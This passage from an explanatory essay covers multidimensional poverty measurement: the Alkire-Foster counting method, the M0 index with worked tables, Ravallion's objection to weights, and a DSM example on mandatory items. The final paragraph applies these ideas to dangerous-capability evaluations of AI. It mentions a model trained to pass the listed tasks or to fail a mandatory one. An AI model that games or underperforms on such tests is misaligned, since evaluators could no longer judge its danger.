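Poverty researchers face a similar choice when they look beyond income. Alkire and Foster (2009), in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement (Revised and Updated)*, set out a method that combines a count with a total that analysts can take apart again. It has three steps for deciding who is poor:

1. Set a minimum level for each dimension, such as five years of schooling. A person below that level has a deprivation.
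2. Give each dimension a weight, so that the weights add up to 100%, and add the weights of the person's deprivations.
3. Call the person poor if the sum reaches a second cutoff, k.

Economists call a poverty rule a "union" if any one deprivation is enough to count a person as poor, and an "intersection" if the person must have all of them. Alkire, Foster and colleagues (2015) note in *Multidimensional Poverty Measurement and Analysis* that a union often labels a very large share of the population poor, and an intersection hardly anyone.

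Their example has four people and four equally weighted dimensions. A 1 marks a deprivation, and k is 50%.

| Person | Income | Schooling | Nutrition | Sanitation | Weighted sum | Poor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | No |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | Yes |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 25% | No |

A union would make three of them poor and an intersection only one. With k at 50%, two are poor.

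To measure poverty in the whole group, Alkire and Foster multiply two figures:

M₀ = H × A

H is the share of people who are poor, here 50%. A is the average share of deprivations among the poor, here (50% + 100%) / 2 = 75%. M₀ is therefore 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. If Person 2 also lacked schooling, A would rise to 87.5% and M₀ to about 0.44, but H, a simple headcount, would stay at 50%.

Each deprivation of a poor person adds 1/16 to M₀, so the total breaks down by dimension. Alkire and colleagues compare this group with a second one that has the same M₀:

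| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Share who are poor (H) | 50% | 75% |
| Average deprivation among the poor (A) | 75% | 50% |
| **M₀** | **0.375** | **0.375** |
| Part due to income | 33% | 33% |
| Part due to schooling | 17% | 33% |
| Part due to nutrition | 17% | 17% |
| Part due to sanitation | 33% | 17% |

A government that saw only 0.375 might give both groups the same help. The breakdown suggests that sanitation deserves more attention in the first group and schooling in the second.

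M₀ still leaves out Person 4's lack of schooling because Person 4 is not poor under the rule. Alkire and colleagues therefore consider the original table useful alongside the index.

### One index or several

The global Multidimensional Poverty Index, which the UN Development Programme publishes with Alkire's research centre at Oxford, sets k at one third. Health, education and living standards each get a third of the weight. Health and education have two indicators each, weighted 1/6, and living standards has six, weighted 1/18. A household can reach one third by being deprived in two of the heavier indicators, one heavier and three lighter ones, or all six lighter ones. That gives 6 + 80 + 1 = 87 minimal combinations.

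The economist Martin Ravallion opposed combining such different things into one index. He preferred to publish separate measures of each dimension and doubted that anyone could justify the weights. The global index, for example, gives the death of a child the same weight as a dirt floor, a wood-burning stove and unsafe drinking water combined.

Alkire and Foster's main answer is that separate measures cannot show who suffers several deprivations at once. In one village of four people, say, a single person lacks income, schooling, nutrition and sanitation. In another village of four, each person lacks a different one of these. Separate measures would show 25% deprivation in every dimension in both villages, but with k at 50%, M₀ is 0.25 in the first and zero in the second.

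That is a strong reason to count each person's deprivations before calculating population totals. It does not justify any particular weights, so Ravallion's objection still applies to them.

### Three repairs

Permanyer and Riffe, in *Multidimensional poverty measurement*, criticise the Alkire-Foster method because a simple count cannot reflect how deprivations interact. Adjusting the weights does not always solve this, but a rule can also make some items mandatory. The DSM's rule for depression requires five of nine symptoms, including at least one of two core symptoms. Suppose each of the seven ordinary symptoms is worth one point. The cutoff must be above seven, or a patient could qualify without a core symptom. One core symptom and four ordinary ones must reach the cutoff, so a core symptom must be worth more than three points. But then both core symptoms and only two ordinary ones would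 also reach it, so a patient with four symptoms would qualify. The DSM therefore has to state the core requirement separately.

Analysts should justify weights by the purpose of the measure. Fried and Nesse's impairment study could supply weights for depression, but they found that symptoms affected work, home management and relationships differently. Weights based on time off work might therefore suit an employer but be useless for judging suicide risk. Analysts should also test how other weights change each indicator's share of the total, not only the total itself. Alkire and colleagues recalculate their first example with income weighted three times as heavily as sanitation. The same two people are poor and M₀ is still 0.375, but income's share rises from 33% to 50% and sanitation's falls from 33% to 17%.

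A total that analysts can break down is more useful than a bare count but less informative than the full record. Suppose Persons 2 and 3 both lacked income and sanitation, and one also lacked schooling while the other was malnourished. H, A, M₀ and every dimension's contribution would stay the same, but nobody would now have all four deprivations. If combinations matter, analysts also have to publish how often each one occurs.

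These repairs only partly carry over to AI. In the supplier fraud example, making the bank account mandatory within the three-of-five rule would stop System A from crossing the threshold and cut the false-alarm profiles from 15 to 10. Patients may hide symptoms and households may exaggerate their hardship, but nobody designs them to pass or fail a test. A developer can train a model on the listed tasks, or train it to fail the mandatory one. The breakdown would then reflect what the developer had trained for, which might have little to do with the danger.
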